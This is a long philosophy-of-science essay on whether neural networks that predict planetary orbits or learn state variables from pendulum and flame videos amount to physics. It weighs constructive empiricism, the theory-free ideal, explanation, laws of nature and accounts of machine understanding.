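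Van Fraassen argues that believing a theory is empirically adequate already goes beyond the evidence, since nobody will ever measure everything, and that believing it is true goes further still. Someone who takes the first risk need not take the second. He is describing what counts as success in science, not what scientists want. Qin's remark about the goal of "any scientist" is about what scientists want, so it is easier to refute, because many scientists say they want to understand things. Even so, the encyclopedia cites a 2020 survey by James Beebe and Finnur Dellsén in which practising scientists' attitudes were largely in line with van Fraassen's account.

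### Whether constructive empiricism covers a black box

Van Fraassen's definition of a theory can include neural networks because it doesn't require a formula. He says that presenting a theory means specifying a family of structures and which parts of them represent observable phenomena. The theory is adequate if the phenomena fit into at least one of the structures. Qin's network produces an orbit from any two starting positions. The orbits it can produce make up a family of structures, and the positions in them are the observable parts.

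By this definition the network is a theory, but not an adequate one. An adequate theory must be right about all actual observable phenomena, including those nobody has observed yet. A comet far beyond Jupiter is as observable as Mars, so the network's errors at that distance count against it. Newton's theory is not strictly adequate either, because it gets the slow turning of Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, so the two differ in their degree of adequacy.

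Van Fraassen also holds that theories should be read literally, whereas instrumentalists treat them as tools for prediction rather than statements that could be true or false. A constructive empiricist takes a theory's statement that electrons exist as a real claim about the world, but can remain agnostic about it. The numbers in a trained network are not claims about anything unobservable, so there is nothing to be agnostic about. "No law of physics in the middle" is closer to instrumentalism than to van Fraassen's view.

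For van Fraassen, accepting a theory also means committing to approach new phenomena with its concepts and, when the acceptance is strong, being willing to explain things in its terms. Physicists use force and mass this way, but it is hard to see how anyone could do the same with a learned model's 1,900 weights.

Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that a general-purpose network is not a scientific representation, however accurate it is. When people use an ordinary scientific model, they let its parts stand for parts of the world and draw conclusions by thinking about how those parts interact. With a general-purpose network, they apply the output to the world without interpreting anything in between. Kieval argues that a network can become a scientific representation if its designers build in constraints drawn from knowledge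 of the subject. Qin's network does well by this standard because its design comes straight from mechanics. The first autoencoder of Chen and colleagues, with its standard image-processing layers, is much closer to the general-purpose kind.

Constructive empiricism can even lead to treating the black box itself as the thing that needs a theory. In a talk on explaining AI systems, Müller (2025) used van Fraassen's ideas to describe such a theory, which would have to be consistent, predict the black box's behavior well enough, and allow an algorithm to revise it.

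### The principle that Qin built in

Qin told the press office that the method goes "directly from data to data". But in the same release Joshua Burby of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a former student of Qin's, said that the code really does learn the laws of physics. He said that Qin had taught the program "the underlying principle used by nature" to determine how any physical system moves, and that this was why it needed so few examples.

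Burby's description fits the method better. Qin wrote the stationary action condition, one of the most general principles in physics, into the training error. The design contains other physics too. The same L applies at every step, so the rule of motion can't change over time. It also applies to all six bodies and takes only positions as inputs, so a planet's own mass can't affect its orbit. Both constraints are true of planets circling the Sun, at least to a very good approximation, and someone had to know or guess that.

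Because the principle is built in, predictions from a discrete action also keep the error in a system's energy within bounds, however many steps they run. Chen and colleagues' video network has no such guarantee.

The condition, in the form Qin uses, doesn't apply to most systems that lose energy, as Qin acknowledges. That rules out the real double pendulum, which has friction in its bearings, and probably the flame, the lava lamp and the air dancer. In the published paper, Qin calls the assumption of an underlying field theory "a strong constraint" on where the method applies. In the 2019 preprint, Qin wrote more bluntly that no machine-learning algorithm is meaningful or effective "without presumptions".

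No one gave the network the inverse-square law of gravity or an explicit statement of F = ma. "No law in the middle" is true if it means that no one supplied these laws. Whether the trained network contains something equivalent to them is a separate, experimental question.

### Andrews against the theory-free ideal

Eric Palmerduca, a graduate student working with Qin, said in the release that "all you need to get going is data". Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, calls the hope behind such remarks the theory-free ideal, and argues that no use of machine learning in science could meet it. Critics of machine learning often also assume that it can work without theory. Boon (2020), in *How scientists are brought back into science*, disputes the idea that machine-made data models could replace scientific knowledge. Andrews objects that Boon still accepts that the machine-learning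 process itself works without theory.

Andrews argues that machine learning needs assumptions beyond the observations because it is a form of induction, extending patterns from observed cases to unobserved ones. David Hume showed in the eighteenth century that induction always needs such assumptions, since no number of past sunrises guarantees another. In machine learning, they enter when people choose a problem, collect data, design a network, decide what counts as an error, and interpret the result.

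The no-free-lunch theorem supports the second step. According to the theorem, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other when results are averaged over all possible worlds with equal weight. For example, a program might record only whether a pendulum is left or right of centre in each of ten frames. If all eleven-frame sequences are equally likely, the next frame is as likely to be "left" as "right", whatever the first ten were. Every rule for predicting it is then correct half the time, including one based on the pendulum equation. A method can do better only if the world has some regularity that the method happens to suit.

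Nobody believes that all sequences are equally likely, so the theorem shows only that learning needs some assumption, not how much physics that assumption must contain. Much of the disagreement between Andrews and Qin comes from their different uses of "theory". Andrews uses the word broadly, to include any prior conception of the subject, while Qin mostly means particular laws such as Newton's.

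Andrews also denies that reliance on theory comes in degrees, which seems too strong. Anyone who assumes inverse-square gravity also assumes that some action governs the planets, but one can assume that some action governs them without assuming inverse-square gravity. Qin assumed less than Newton's law, which has some value even though Qin still relied on some theory.

One of Andrews's two case studies concerns a method much like the compression of video. Biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of millions of cells. A popular procedure reduces these data to tens of dimensions and then to two, and researchers look for groups of related cells in the resulting plot. People have promoted it as a way to analyze data without human bias. In 2021, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested the procedure on a known shape. The two-dimensional plot hid the original structure and showed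 groupings that did not exist.

Andrews blames the theory-free ideal for this failure, because it discouraged researchers from saying what they were looking for and which distances mattered. That is plausible, but one case can't show that the ideal was responsible rather than ordinary carelessness. The biologists also chose two dimensions because a plot has two, whereas Chen and colleagues tried to measure the number of dimensions in their video data. They tested their method on pendulums, where the right answer was known, before drawing conclusions about flames.

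### What "no prior knowledge" leaves in

Chen and colleagues say that their algorithm works "without any prior knowledge of the underlying physics", and a review, *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), repeats the claim. Later in their paper they explain it more narrowly: nobody tells the program which variables to measure or which mathematical building blocks to use. This narrower claim is correct. But the method still depends on several assumptions about the filmed system and the filming:

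- The system is deterministic. Chen and colleagues treat each state as a function of the one before. If a flame could equally well lean left or right next, a network trained on squared error would do best by drawing the average of the two, a blur that never occurs.
- The rule of motion stays the same throughout. A fan whose battery was running down would violate this, unless the battery's charge counted as part of the state.
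- Two frames reveal the whole state. A weight sliding unseen inside a hollow rod would affect the motion without appearing in the picture.
- The number of state variables is finite and small enough to estimate. Physicists describe the gas in a flame by its temperature and velocity at every point, which is infinitely many numbers. A count of 24 makes sense only if the flame settles into a far smaller range of states.
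- The camera is fixed. If someone panned across the scene while filming, the direction of the camera would be one more thing that varied, and the count could include it.
- The frame rate is high enough. A rod that turns 350 degrees clockwise between frames looks the same as one that turns 10 degrees anticlockwise.

Chen and colleagues ask for an "appropriate" interval between frames and warn that hidden factors or a bad sampling rate could keep the data from capturing the real physics. They also disturbed the input frames of trained networks by covering part of the picture with a coloured square, changing part of the background, or adding noise. This affected rollouts through the neural state variables less than those through longer latent vectors. These tests show some tolerance of bad images, but they don't cover a moving camera or a hidden variable.

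None of the assumptions involves angles, gravity or pendulums, so the method does discover something that nobody put in. But the assumptions are still prior beliefs about the physics, and they are much safer for a pendulum than for a fire. Counting neighbours gives a number for any set of points, including random noise, so the program gives no warning when the assumptions fail. Someone who knows about fires has to decide whether to trust the number.

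### Keeping the aim without theory-freedom

A defender of Qin can accept all of this and still hold that prediction is the aim of science, because Andrews's argument is about what a method needs in order to work, not what science aims to do. People can build the action principle into a network purely to improve its predictions, and they can test whether it does by training another network without the principle and comparing the two on new orbits.

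Van Fraassen had already done something similar. The logical positivists, earlier empiricists who distrusted talk of unobservable things, had hoped to remove theoretical language from science. He thought this impossible and unnecessary, and kept the theories but required scientists to believe less about them. Mohler and Monton (2025) explain in *Notes to Constructive Empiricism* that a fuller account of science could add other aims to his view, provided that truth about the unobservable is not among them and empirical adequacy still comes first. Understanding could be one of these aims, so Qin did not need to defend a claim as strong as "the ultimate goal".

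This form of the view is more defensible, but it sets a high standard. It counts a model as physics if the model predicts every observation, and Qin's network predicts only the paths of small bodies around one star, with errors that grow beyond the planets it was trained on. Newton's laws also cover the tides and the fall of a stone, which are just as observable.

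## The view that prediction without laws is only curve fitting

More data could fix the narrow coverage of Qin's network. Someone might one day train a network on planets, tides and falling stones together, and it might predict them all well. Critics hold that even this network would only be fitting curves. Some say it would lack any account of what exists, and others say it would lack an explanation or a law.

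### Naked predictions

Newton's calculation of an orbit uses masses, forces and accelerations, each of which stands for something in the world. A neural network gets from input to output through layers of numbers, and Hooker and Hooker point out that people can usually interpret only the first and last layers. They therefore call the results naked predictions. In their view, the network contains no account of what exists, neither a rival account nor one that cleaner data would reveal.

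Hooker and Hooker also set a fair test for this complaint: any further aim of science must add something valuable that prediction doesn't already provide. Most of the usual defences of interpretable models do badly on this test. One defence is that someone who knows the force that holds the solar system together can apply it to another star and start calculating at once. Hooker and Hooker reply that the input–output relationships for the other star would serve just as well. That reply seems too quick, because it assumes somebody already has those relationships. A team sending the first probe to a newly found planet has no record of earlier probes to learn from.

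For Hooker and Hooker, the remaining defence is that people value knowing what the world is made of for its own sake. Someone like Qin, who thinks prediction is the goal, need not share that value.

They also raise an objection to their own view. If Newton had been unable to deduce the law of gravity but had compared a learning machine's internal states for various planets and moons, he would probably have found hundreds of pages of numerical relationships. No person could use them, but a Martian might be comfortable with them. If "interpretable" only means convenient for human readers, a model isn't at fault because those readers can't interpret it.

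Besides convenience, another test is whether the Martian could use the pages to work out how the Moon would move if the Earth had twice its mass, or which of the pages also apply to another star. If so, the pages would contain a theory, though a very long one. A Martian that could only run them as a program on cases like those already recorded would be no better off than a person with a network.

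### Variables without units

The variables that Chen and colleagues extracted from video have no units, as Kramer observes, and may not correspond to physical quantities such as pressure or temperature. An expert still has to work out what the variables mean.

Missing units matter because physicists learn a lot from units. A pendulum's length l is in metres, and the strength of gravity g is in metres per second squared. The only way to combine the two into a time is √(l/g), so the time taken by a small swing must be a fixed number multiplied by √(l/g). Physicists can work this out without solving the equation of motion. They can't reason this way about a latent variable that runs from −1.3 to 2.1 and has no units.

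Units are often easier to add than laws. A state variable doesn't need a physical dimension. An angle in radians, for example, has none because it is a ratio of two lengths. The camera's frame rate gives the time in seconds. Metres are harder to get, because a small pendulum near the camera can look like a large one further away. But the larger pendulum swings more slowly, so someone who knows the strength of gravity can work out a pendulum's length from the timing. An expert mainly has to supply the connection between a learned variable and other measurements, which also determines the variable's unit.

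### What would happen if

A field guide can describe a bird perfectly without explaining why the bird looks that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, such a description is "merely descriptive" under all the main philosophical accounts of explanation, though the accounts differ on what it lacks.

In an influential answer, the philosopher James Woodward (1997) discusses a derivation of the strength of an electric field. The derivation shows that the observed field was to be expected, and also how the field would have differed under other conditions. On this account, an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Many of these questions concern interventions, in which someone changes one thing from outside and lets the rest respond.

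A model can predict well without correctly predicting the effects of interventions. Suppose a lamp casts the pendulum's shadow on the wall in every training video. A network could work out the rod's angle from the shadow and predict the next frame accurately. If someone blocked the part of the light that casts the shadow, the pendulum would keep swinging, but the predictions would fail. The training videos can't show whether a network relies on the rod or the shadow, because the two always move together.

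The pendulum equation has no term for a shadow, so a physicist who trusts it expects the shadow to make no difference. The physicist can also add terms for things nobody has filmed. If a motor applies a twisting force τ to a pendulum with mass m at the end of a light rod, the equation becomes

θ″ = −(g/l) sin θ + τ/(ml²)

and friction would add another term. With a trained network, it is hard to know which of thousands of weights to change to represent a motor.

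On the other hand, people can use any predictor to answer some what-if questions. They can give a video network two frames showing a new angle and speed, and Qin used the planetary network to make predictions for probes at several launch speeds. A network trained on videos of pendulums with and without motors, with the shadow switched on and off at random, could help answer far more questions. Predictors therefore differ in how many such questions they can help answer, and it is wrong to say that a fitted predictor explains nothing. As with the length of the rod, though, each new kind of question may require new videos.

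### Many phenomena under few principles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that supporters of Woodward's approach can accept that some explanations aren't causal. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science explains by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept without a reason. Philip Kitcher later developed a related view, in which scientists explain by using the same few patterns of argument to derive many conclusions. Newton's mechanics does very well by both standards because it covers such a wide range of phenomena. Three networks trained separately on a pendulum, a lava lamp and a fire don't reduce the number of independent facts.

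*Deep Learning Applied to Scientific Discovery* (Vervoort, Shevlin and colleagues, 2021) looked at how far programs had got with unification. One program, Tailin Wu and Max Tegmark's AI Physicist (2019), learned how a particle moves under several simple forces, such as uniform gravity or a spring. It then grouped laws that differed only in the value of a constant, and Wu and Tegmark called each group a "master theory".

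Vervoort and colleagues object that this is still one law with an adjustable constant. Newton's mechanics, by contrast, covers both gravity and springs, whose force formulas have different forms. In 2021 they found no concrete proposal for how a program could get from particular laws to such a general theory. They suggest that physicists often make this step by applying principles about laws. Einstein, for instance, required the laws of physics to be the same for all observers moving at constant velocity relative to one another.

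Hooker and Hooker again offer an argument for prediction without laws. If a network can learn any input–output relationship, it can learn all those that the unified theory covers, and someone who only wants predictions needs nothing more. A single network trained on many systems might unify them in its own way, or it might store a separate rule for each, and accurate predictions wouldn't show which. A better test would be whether training on springs reduces the number of pendulum videos the network needs.

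### Epicycles

In the second century, the astronomer Ptolemy described a planet as moving around a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle. Mathematicians building on Joseph Fourier's work from the early nineteenth century later showed that, with enough circles, such a scheme can trace almost any closed path as closely as one likes.

For example, suppose an astronomer records a planet at four equally spaced times, at the points (3, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), after which it repeats its path. Let φ be an angle that equals 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees at those times. The formulas

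x = 0.5 + 1.5 cos φ + 0.5 cos 2φ + 0.5 cos φ

y = 1.5 sin φ + 0.5 sin 2φ − 0.5 sin φ

give all four points exactly. They describe a centre shifted by 0.5 and three circles. One has radius 1.5 and turns once per cycle, one has radius 0.5 and turns twice, and the last has radius 0.5 and turns once backwards.

If the astronomer had written down (7, 0) for the first point by mistake, adding 1 to the shift and to each radius would again give a perfect fit. Since the circles can fit a mistake as well as the real path, a perfect fit is no evidence that the planet moves on circles.

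The four points don't determine how the circles turn. If the last circle turns three times forwards instead of once backwards, the path still goes through all four points. But halfway in time between the first two, the planet is at about (1.9, 1.2) in one version and about (1.2, 1.9) in the other.

Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Position*, use Ptolemy to argue that accuracy alone doesn't decide between theories. They say that Ptolemy's model predicted new observations as accurately as Kepler's, and that astronomers preferred Kepler's because it agreed with other new ideas, including Newton's gravity. This history is doubtful, because Kepler's ellipses greatly improved the predictions and Newton published the law of gravity 78 years after Kepler published the ellipse. A better example is the seven ways of calculating orbits that Newton knew of, which were about equally accurate.

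The epicycle argument is strong against fit to old data but much weaker against successful prediction, because people can test a flexible model on new data. A fifth observation, halfway between the first two, would rule out at least one set of circles. People who train networks hold back some data for such tests, and a model that has merely memorized its training data will usually do badly on the rest. Hooker and Hooker add that machine learning is "not so much unfalsifiable as self-correcting", because further data can always improve the fit.

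The flexibility of a fitted curve isn't always an advantage. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated from Newton's law. They couldn't adjust the law to suit one planet, so Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the discrepancy, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that place. With a flexible curve, astronomers could have refitted the path of Uranus and removed the discrepancy, along with the clue to Neptune. This may be the best example of a law leading to a prediction because it couldn't be adjusted.

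### Laws as the best summary

Critics who say that a network lacks laws need an account of what a law is, and a law must be more than a statement that is true everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares the statement that all gold spheres are less than a mile across with the same statement about uranium spheres. Both are probably true, but only the statement about uranium looks like a law, because a uranium sphere that large would exceed the critical mass and could not exist. No one has made a gold sphere that large, but one seems physically possible.

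John Stuart Mill, Frank Ramsey and David Lewis developed an account that explains the difference. It compares systems of true statements, each made up of some axioms and everything that follows from them. A system is stronger if it implies more about the world, and simpler if its axioms can be stated more briefly. The laws are the general statements in the system that best balances strength and simplicity. The uranium statement belongs to that system without needing its own axiom, because it follows from quantum theory and facts about uranium. The gold statement would need a new axiom, which would add very little strength.

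A pendulum's equation of motion is both simple and strong, whereas a list of every position the pendulum ever takes is strong but far from simple, and "the rod moves" is simple but weak. The critics can use these two standards to make a precise charge against Qin's planetary network, because the network is both weaker and far less simple than Newton's law.

The same account also weakens their position, because it treats a law as a kind of summary. A law then differs from a well-fitted curve only in degree, in how much it covers and how concisely. Meyer (2025), in *Best Systems in Lawless Worlds*, objects that the account implies that there are laws even in worlds that have none, since even a very disorderly world has a best summary.

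Critics who want a sharper distinction between laws and regularities can turn to David Armstrong, who held that a law is a relation of necessity between properties. On his view, being made of uranium necessitates that a sphere is less than a mile across. Lewis replied that calling the relation "necessitation" doesn't show that it can necessitate anything. Armstrong's view is also of little help in judging a network, because the videos would be the same whether there was such a law or only a perfect regularity.

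### Grue and the choice of variables

How simple a statement is depends on the vocabulary. *Accept no substitutes* (Sider 2024) restates an extreme example that troubled Lewis, in which someone invents a word, F, that applies only to things in a world exactly like ours. "Everything is F" would be a very short axiom from which every truth about the world followed. It would win the competition, and every accident, including the sizes of gold spheres, would count as a law.

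Nelson Goodman had already shown that it's hard to ban such words. His best-known example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, is the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two claims imply different colours for an emerald first examined after t.

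We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with. Suppose people had grown up with "grue" and with "bleen", which means blue if examined before t and otherwise green. They would define "green" as grue if examined before t and otherwise bleen, so "green" would be the word whose definition mentioned a time. The two languages are symmetrical, so logic alone doesn't determine which one to use. Goodman's answer was that "green" has a better record of past use in predictions, but that doesn't help much with a new latent variable, which has no record.

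State variables raise the same problem. The pendulum equation is short when written in terms of angle and angular velocity. For a pendulum without friction, the law is even simpler in terms of the energy and the fraction of the current cycle completed, because the energy stays the same and the fraction grows at a steady rate that depends on the energy. The difficult part is then converting these variables back to angles. An encoder can similarly move complexity out of the law and into the variables, so a short law for learned variables means little until someone has also examined how the encoder produces them.

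This makes the choice of variables part of the theory. It also partly supports Chen and colleagues, since finding good variables is part of finding a law.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a vocabulary good. Lewis required competing systems to use words for "perfectly natural" properties, the fundamental ones that make up the basic facts of the world. Sider defends this requirement by arguing that physicists already look for such properties, as when they introduced spin. Demarest and Wilhelm (2026), in *Three Ontological Options for the Laws of the Best System*, mention versions of the account that make the best system relative to a chosen vocabulary. Urbaniak and Leuridan (2018), in *Challenging Lewis's challenge to the best system account of lawhood*, argue that the problem is less serious than Lewis thought and needs neither solution.

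A defender of prediction can also appeal to Dorst's *Toward a Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature*, which argues that laws are the principles most useful for prediction to creatures like us. Someone lost in a maze would rather have directions based on what they can see than a total count of left and right turns, although the count might summarize the route more neatly. Similarly, a law of motion that included the number of particles in the universe would be useless, because nobody could find out that number. Useful principles should need only nearby and present facts, and they should apply to many systems, so that people don't have to discover a new principle for each one.

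By this standard, the video networks have the advantage of needing only two frames to make a prediction, but they don't apply widely, because Chen and colleagues trained a new network for each system. So even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to prefer the pendulum equation.

### Where understanding matters

Hogg, an astrophysicist, and Villar, a mathematician, extend these complaints to machine learning in general. They say that in its ontology (its list of what exists) "only the data exist", and that people judge a model by how well it predicts data kept out of training, so its internal numbers don't matter. Someone using a network with 23 layers will readily switch to one with 42 if it works better, but a physicist could not change the number of quarks in a proton so freely.

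Hogg and Villar argue that the main discoveries in the natural sciences are about hidden structure. When Edwin Hubble and Milton Humason showed that the universe is expanding, astronomers could predict how much the light of other galaxies would shift towards red, but the discovery mattered because it revealed something about the age and history of the universe. Hogg and Villar doubt that anyone would have thought it important if Hubble and Humason had instead announced a network that predicted the shifts.

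They argue that machine learning is both good and bad for science. It is good for the parts of a project that nobody needs to understand. For example, astronomers who map the faint radiation left over from the early universe have to remove the glow of the Milky Way, and a flexible model is enough if it removes that glow accurately.

Replacing a computationally demanding simulation with a network can be harmful. Hogg and Villar imagine two teams that do this, one getting the expected result and the other a surprising one. Rerunning the full simulation takes a lot of computation, so people are much more likely to do it to check the surprising result. An error that happens to produce the expected answer may therefore go unnoticed. Replacing a physical simulation of a fire with a learned video model would carry the same risk.

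Yet they end with some sympathy for the other side. When Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, it changed what physicists thought existed, but the data stayed the same. They suggest, without recommending it, that science might benefit from moving slightly closer to the outlook of machine learning.

### Systems without a short law

It may also be unreasonable to demand a short law for some systems. The equations for a fluid are fairly short, but a lava lamp's motion is so complicated that physicists have to calculate it step by step on a computer. Hooker and Hooker say that knowledge gained this way isn't very different from pure input–output knowledge, except that people still know what the basic parts are. If a learned model describes the lamp with eight variables, there may be no short equation for how they change, even though there is one for the fluid.

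Physics has also accepted formulas before anyone could explain them. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found one for the wavelengths of visible light that hydrogen gives off:

wavelength = 364.56 nanometres × n²/(n² − 4)

With n equal to 3, 4, 5 and 6, Balmer's formula gives wavelengths of about 656, 486, 434 and 410 nanometres, which closely match the four lines he started from. Larger values of n gave the correct wavelengths for further lines. Balmer did not know why the formula worked, but physicists still treated it as a discovery.

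Balmer's formula is a good reply to anyone who says that a fitted formula can't be physics until it has an explanation, but it is weaker support for counting a black-box model as physics. The formula has one adjustable constant, and anyone can see the whole numbers in it. Johannes Rydberg generalized it by writing it as 1/wavelength = R × (1/2² − 1/n²), where R is a constant and n is a whole number greater than 2. Replacing the 2 with another whole number gives other series of hydrogen lines. In 1913 Niels Bohr explained the whole numbers by proposing that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies. A network fitted to the same lines might have predicted the wavelengths just as well, but Bohr would have had to find the whole numbers in its weights.

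## The view that learned models are partial knowledge on the way to theory

Several philosophers and engineers see learned models as real but incomplete knowledge, like Balmer's formula, which physicists used for 28 years before Bohr explained it. They disagree about what these models have already achieved and what is still missing.

A double pendulum is a good test of their views. Suppose a network has compressed video of the pendulum into four numbers, and each set of values corresponds to exactly one state of the pendulum, but nobody can work out what any of the numbers stands for. The real case came close to this. Columbia Engineering reported that two of the four variables loosely matched the angles of the arms. The team tried matching the other two to velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no perfect match.

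Correctness in this sense rules out even some variables that Chen and colleagues suggest. They offer kinetic and potential energy as alternative state variables for a single pendulum, but the two energies don't determine its state. The potential energy is the same at 20 degrees to the left as at 20 degrees to the right, and the kinetic energy at a given speed is the same whichever way the rod is moving, so one pair of energies can correspond to four different states.

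### Variables first, laws later

Chen and colleagues argue that nearly all physical laws are relationships between state variables, so people must identify the variables before they can discover the laws. They say that people could not develop thermodynamics until they had concepts such as temperature, energy and entropy, or the mechanics of solids until they had stress and strain. Columbia Engineering called the variables "a precursor to any theory" in its press release.

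On this view, finding the network's four unreadable variables completes one stage of physics, and the next is left to other people. Chen and colleagues list translating such variables into physics that people can interpret as future work. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* describes the stage they tackled, identifying state variables, as the main unsolved problem in the field. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) discusses programs from the 1970s and 1980s that tried to generate concepts, and considers it still unresolved how a machine could invent concepts that its designers never specified. Finding four new variables for a filmed pendulum is a small step toward that kind of invention.

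Variables have not always come before laws in the way Chen and colleagues suggest. Rudolf Clausius stated the second law of thermodynamics in 1850 and named entropy only in 1865, after using the law to show that such a quantity exists. If variables and laws often develop together, physicists may not know whether a variable is good until they try to write laws with it. The four unreadable numbers might be the variables physicists need, or they might need replacing as soon as someone tries to write an equation for them.

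Interpreting the learned variables may also require the theory that they were supposed to lead to. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022), a conference abstract, uses the term "semantic opacity" for cases where people can turn a model's output into scientific concepts only by making theoretical assumptions about the subject they are studying. This is a minor problem with a double pendulum, because physicists already have the theory and can compare the learned variables with known quantities, but with a flame they may not know which quantities to try.

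### Freeborn's conditions for understanding

The philosopher David Freeborn asks whether a trained network itself understands anything. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a deliberately thin definition that could apply to a person, a machine or an organisation. A system understands a property of some target, to a degree, if it meets four conditions:

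- Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property without memorizing it.
- Bridge principles, which are stable rules, connect the terms of the model to the target.
- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

For a video network, the bridge principles include the steps that turn a scene into pixels and those that turn the network's output into a prediction. Freeborn counts them as part of the system only if they are fixed in advance and run automatically. A probe trained afterwards can provide evidence about what the network encodes, but it doesn't add to the network's understanding. By this standard, the double pendulum network can derive the next frames but not the angles of the arms. If engineers attached a program that measured the angles in every predicted frame, the combined system could derive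 the angles too.

To separate tracking from memorizing, Freeborn uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. A pattern in data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list and still supports prediction. In symbols, a hypothesis H compresses the data D if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(D) is the length of the complete list, L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever someone must add to recover the data from the hypothesis.

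For example, suppose a program records whether a pendulum is left or right of centre in 1,000 frames. A complete list takes 1,000 bits. If the pendulum spends 20 frames on each side in turn, a rule describing this might take 50 bits. If the program mislabels 30 frames, specifying the position of each error takes about 10 bits, or 300 in total. The rule and its exceptions come to 350 bits, fewer than the 1,000 in the complete list, so the pattern is real even though it isn't perfect.

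Compression comes in degrees. In one demonstration, Freeborn trained a network with 4,481 adjustable numbers on 262,144 values of a function that equals zero on the surface of a ring. If we ignore the network's small errors and just count numbers, this is a compression of about 58 to one. But the formula that generated the values has only two constants, the radii of the ring, so the network captures a real pattern but uses many more numbers than necessary.

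A network can also compress its data by relying on a misleading cue, such as the background of a picture. Freeborn therefore adds a robustness test, in which changing features irrelevant to the property should barely affect the predictions. Chen and colleagues ran similar tests with disturbed input frames.

### Two networks for the orbit of Mars

Freeborn applies the conditions to a network that might have helped Kepler. The data are 12 of the recorded oppositions of Mars, when the planet stands opposite the Sun in the sky, and 10 further observations. A baseline version takes a date and directly predicts the position of Mars in the sky. A "Keplerian" version adjusts the size, shape, orientation and period of an elliptical orbit, then uses fixed geometry to convert these into a position.

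The Keplerian version gave an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, compared with modern values of about 0.093 and 687 days. Freeborn concludes that this version understands more, because it derives the observed positions from a simple orbit.

Freeborn also credits the baseline version with capturing the loops that Mars makes when it appears to move backwards. This seems generous. Oppositions come about 780 days apart, and the backward motion lasts only about ten weeks each time, so a curve fitted to 22 dates can hardly show the shape of a loop. The Keplerian version's success also needs qualifying, because Freeborn built in the ellipse, the central Sun and the rule of equal areas. Freeborn accepts that how much credit the learning deserves is debatable, but points out that Kepler also searched within a limited family of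 curves. The example at least shows that a network's results depend heavily on the variables in which it learns.

### Fractured understanding

Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis holds that deep networks often achieve real understanding but usually fall short of the scientific ideal in three ways. Their understanding is symbolically misaligned, meaning their internal variables don't correspond to the natural variables of the system being modelled. It is not explicitly reductive, because they don't derive the behaviour from anything more fundamental. It is also only weakly unifying, because they tend to rely on a patchwork of local rules instead of a few principles that apply everywhere.

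The double pendulum network, with its four unreadable variables, closely fits this description. It tracks a real regularity, but in unfamiliar coordinates. It doesn't derive the motion from gravity and the lengths of the arms, and it covers only one pendulum. Freeborn would still say that it understands something about how the pendulum moves.

Freeborn attributes the fractures to the fact that training rewards only low error. A patchwork is often easier to find than a general rule, and once it predicts well, further training gives little reward for replacing it. But some networks do get beyond a patchwork. Freeborn trained one to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, using 60 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered nearly all of the training pairs correctly but failed on most of the others, as a memorizing system would. After much more training,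 its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly perfect. The training included a penalty on large weights, and Freeborn reports that without such a penalty a network like this never stops memorizing. The task also had a simple rule to find, whereas the motion of a flame may not follow one.

Unreadable variables may also become readable once someone thinks of the right description. Freeborn discusses a network that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board. When they labelled each disc black or white, they needed fairly complex probes to recover the board from the network's internal numbers. Neel Nanda later found that much simpler probes worked if the labels were "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player to move. The two unidentified pendulum variables might likewise match some quantity that nobody has tried.

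### Learned models as toy models

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2019) that the main limit on understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, which she calls link uncertainty. She considers the model's complexity or opacity less important.

The link between the network and the double pendulum is strong. Physicists know independently that four is the right number of variables, and they can check the predicted motion against measured angles. Sullivan's account therefore implies that the network can help people understand the pendulum even if they can't interpret its variables. The link is much weaker for a fire, where nobody knows the right number. An awkward consequence is that learned variables support understanding best where physicists already have a theory. A critic could also object that a strong link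 gives people grounds to trust the network but doesn't explain why the pendulum moves as it does.

Sullivan's later paper *Do ML models represent their targets?* compares learned models to toy models, which are extremely simple and leave out or distort most of their subject. For example, the economist Thomas Schelling used a checkerboard to model racial segregation in cities. Each piece moves if too few of its neighbours are the same colour, and even mild preferences lead to a segregated board. No real city works like this, since moving costs money and institutions discriminate, yet many people think the model teaches something about cities.

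Sullivan offers two explanations of how this is possible. One, from the philosopher James Nguyen, is that a model represents its target if people can use a suitable translation key to draw true conclusions about the target from the model, even if the two don't resemble each other. For example, a colour-inverted photograph supports the same conclusions about a person's appearance as the original if the viewer knows the colours are inverted. The pendulum network's decoder is such a key because it turns the four numbers into a picture of the arms. The numbers can therefore represent the pendulum's state even though nobody has a key that turns them directly into velocities.

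Sullivan's other explanation is that toy models provide "how-possibly" explanations, which describe how something could happen without establishing that it happens that way. A learned model of a fire might show that a few variables could produce flames like those in the video, which would be a useful hypothesis but not yet a discovery about fire.

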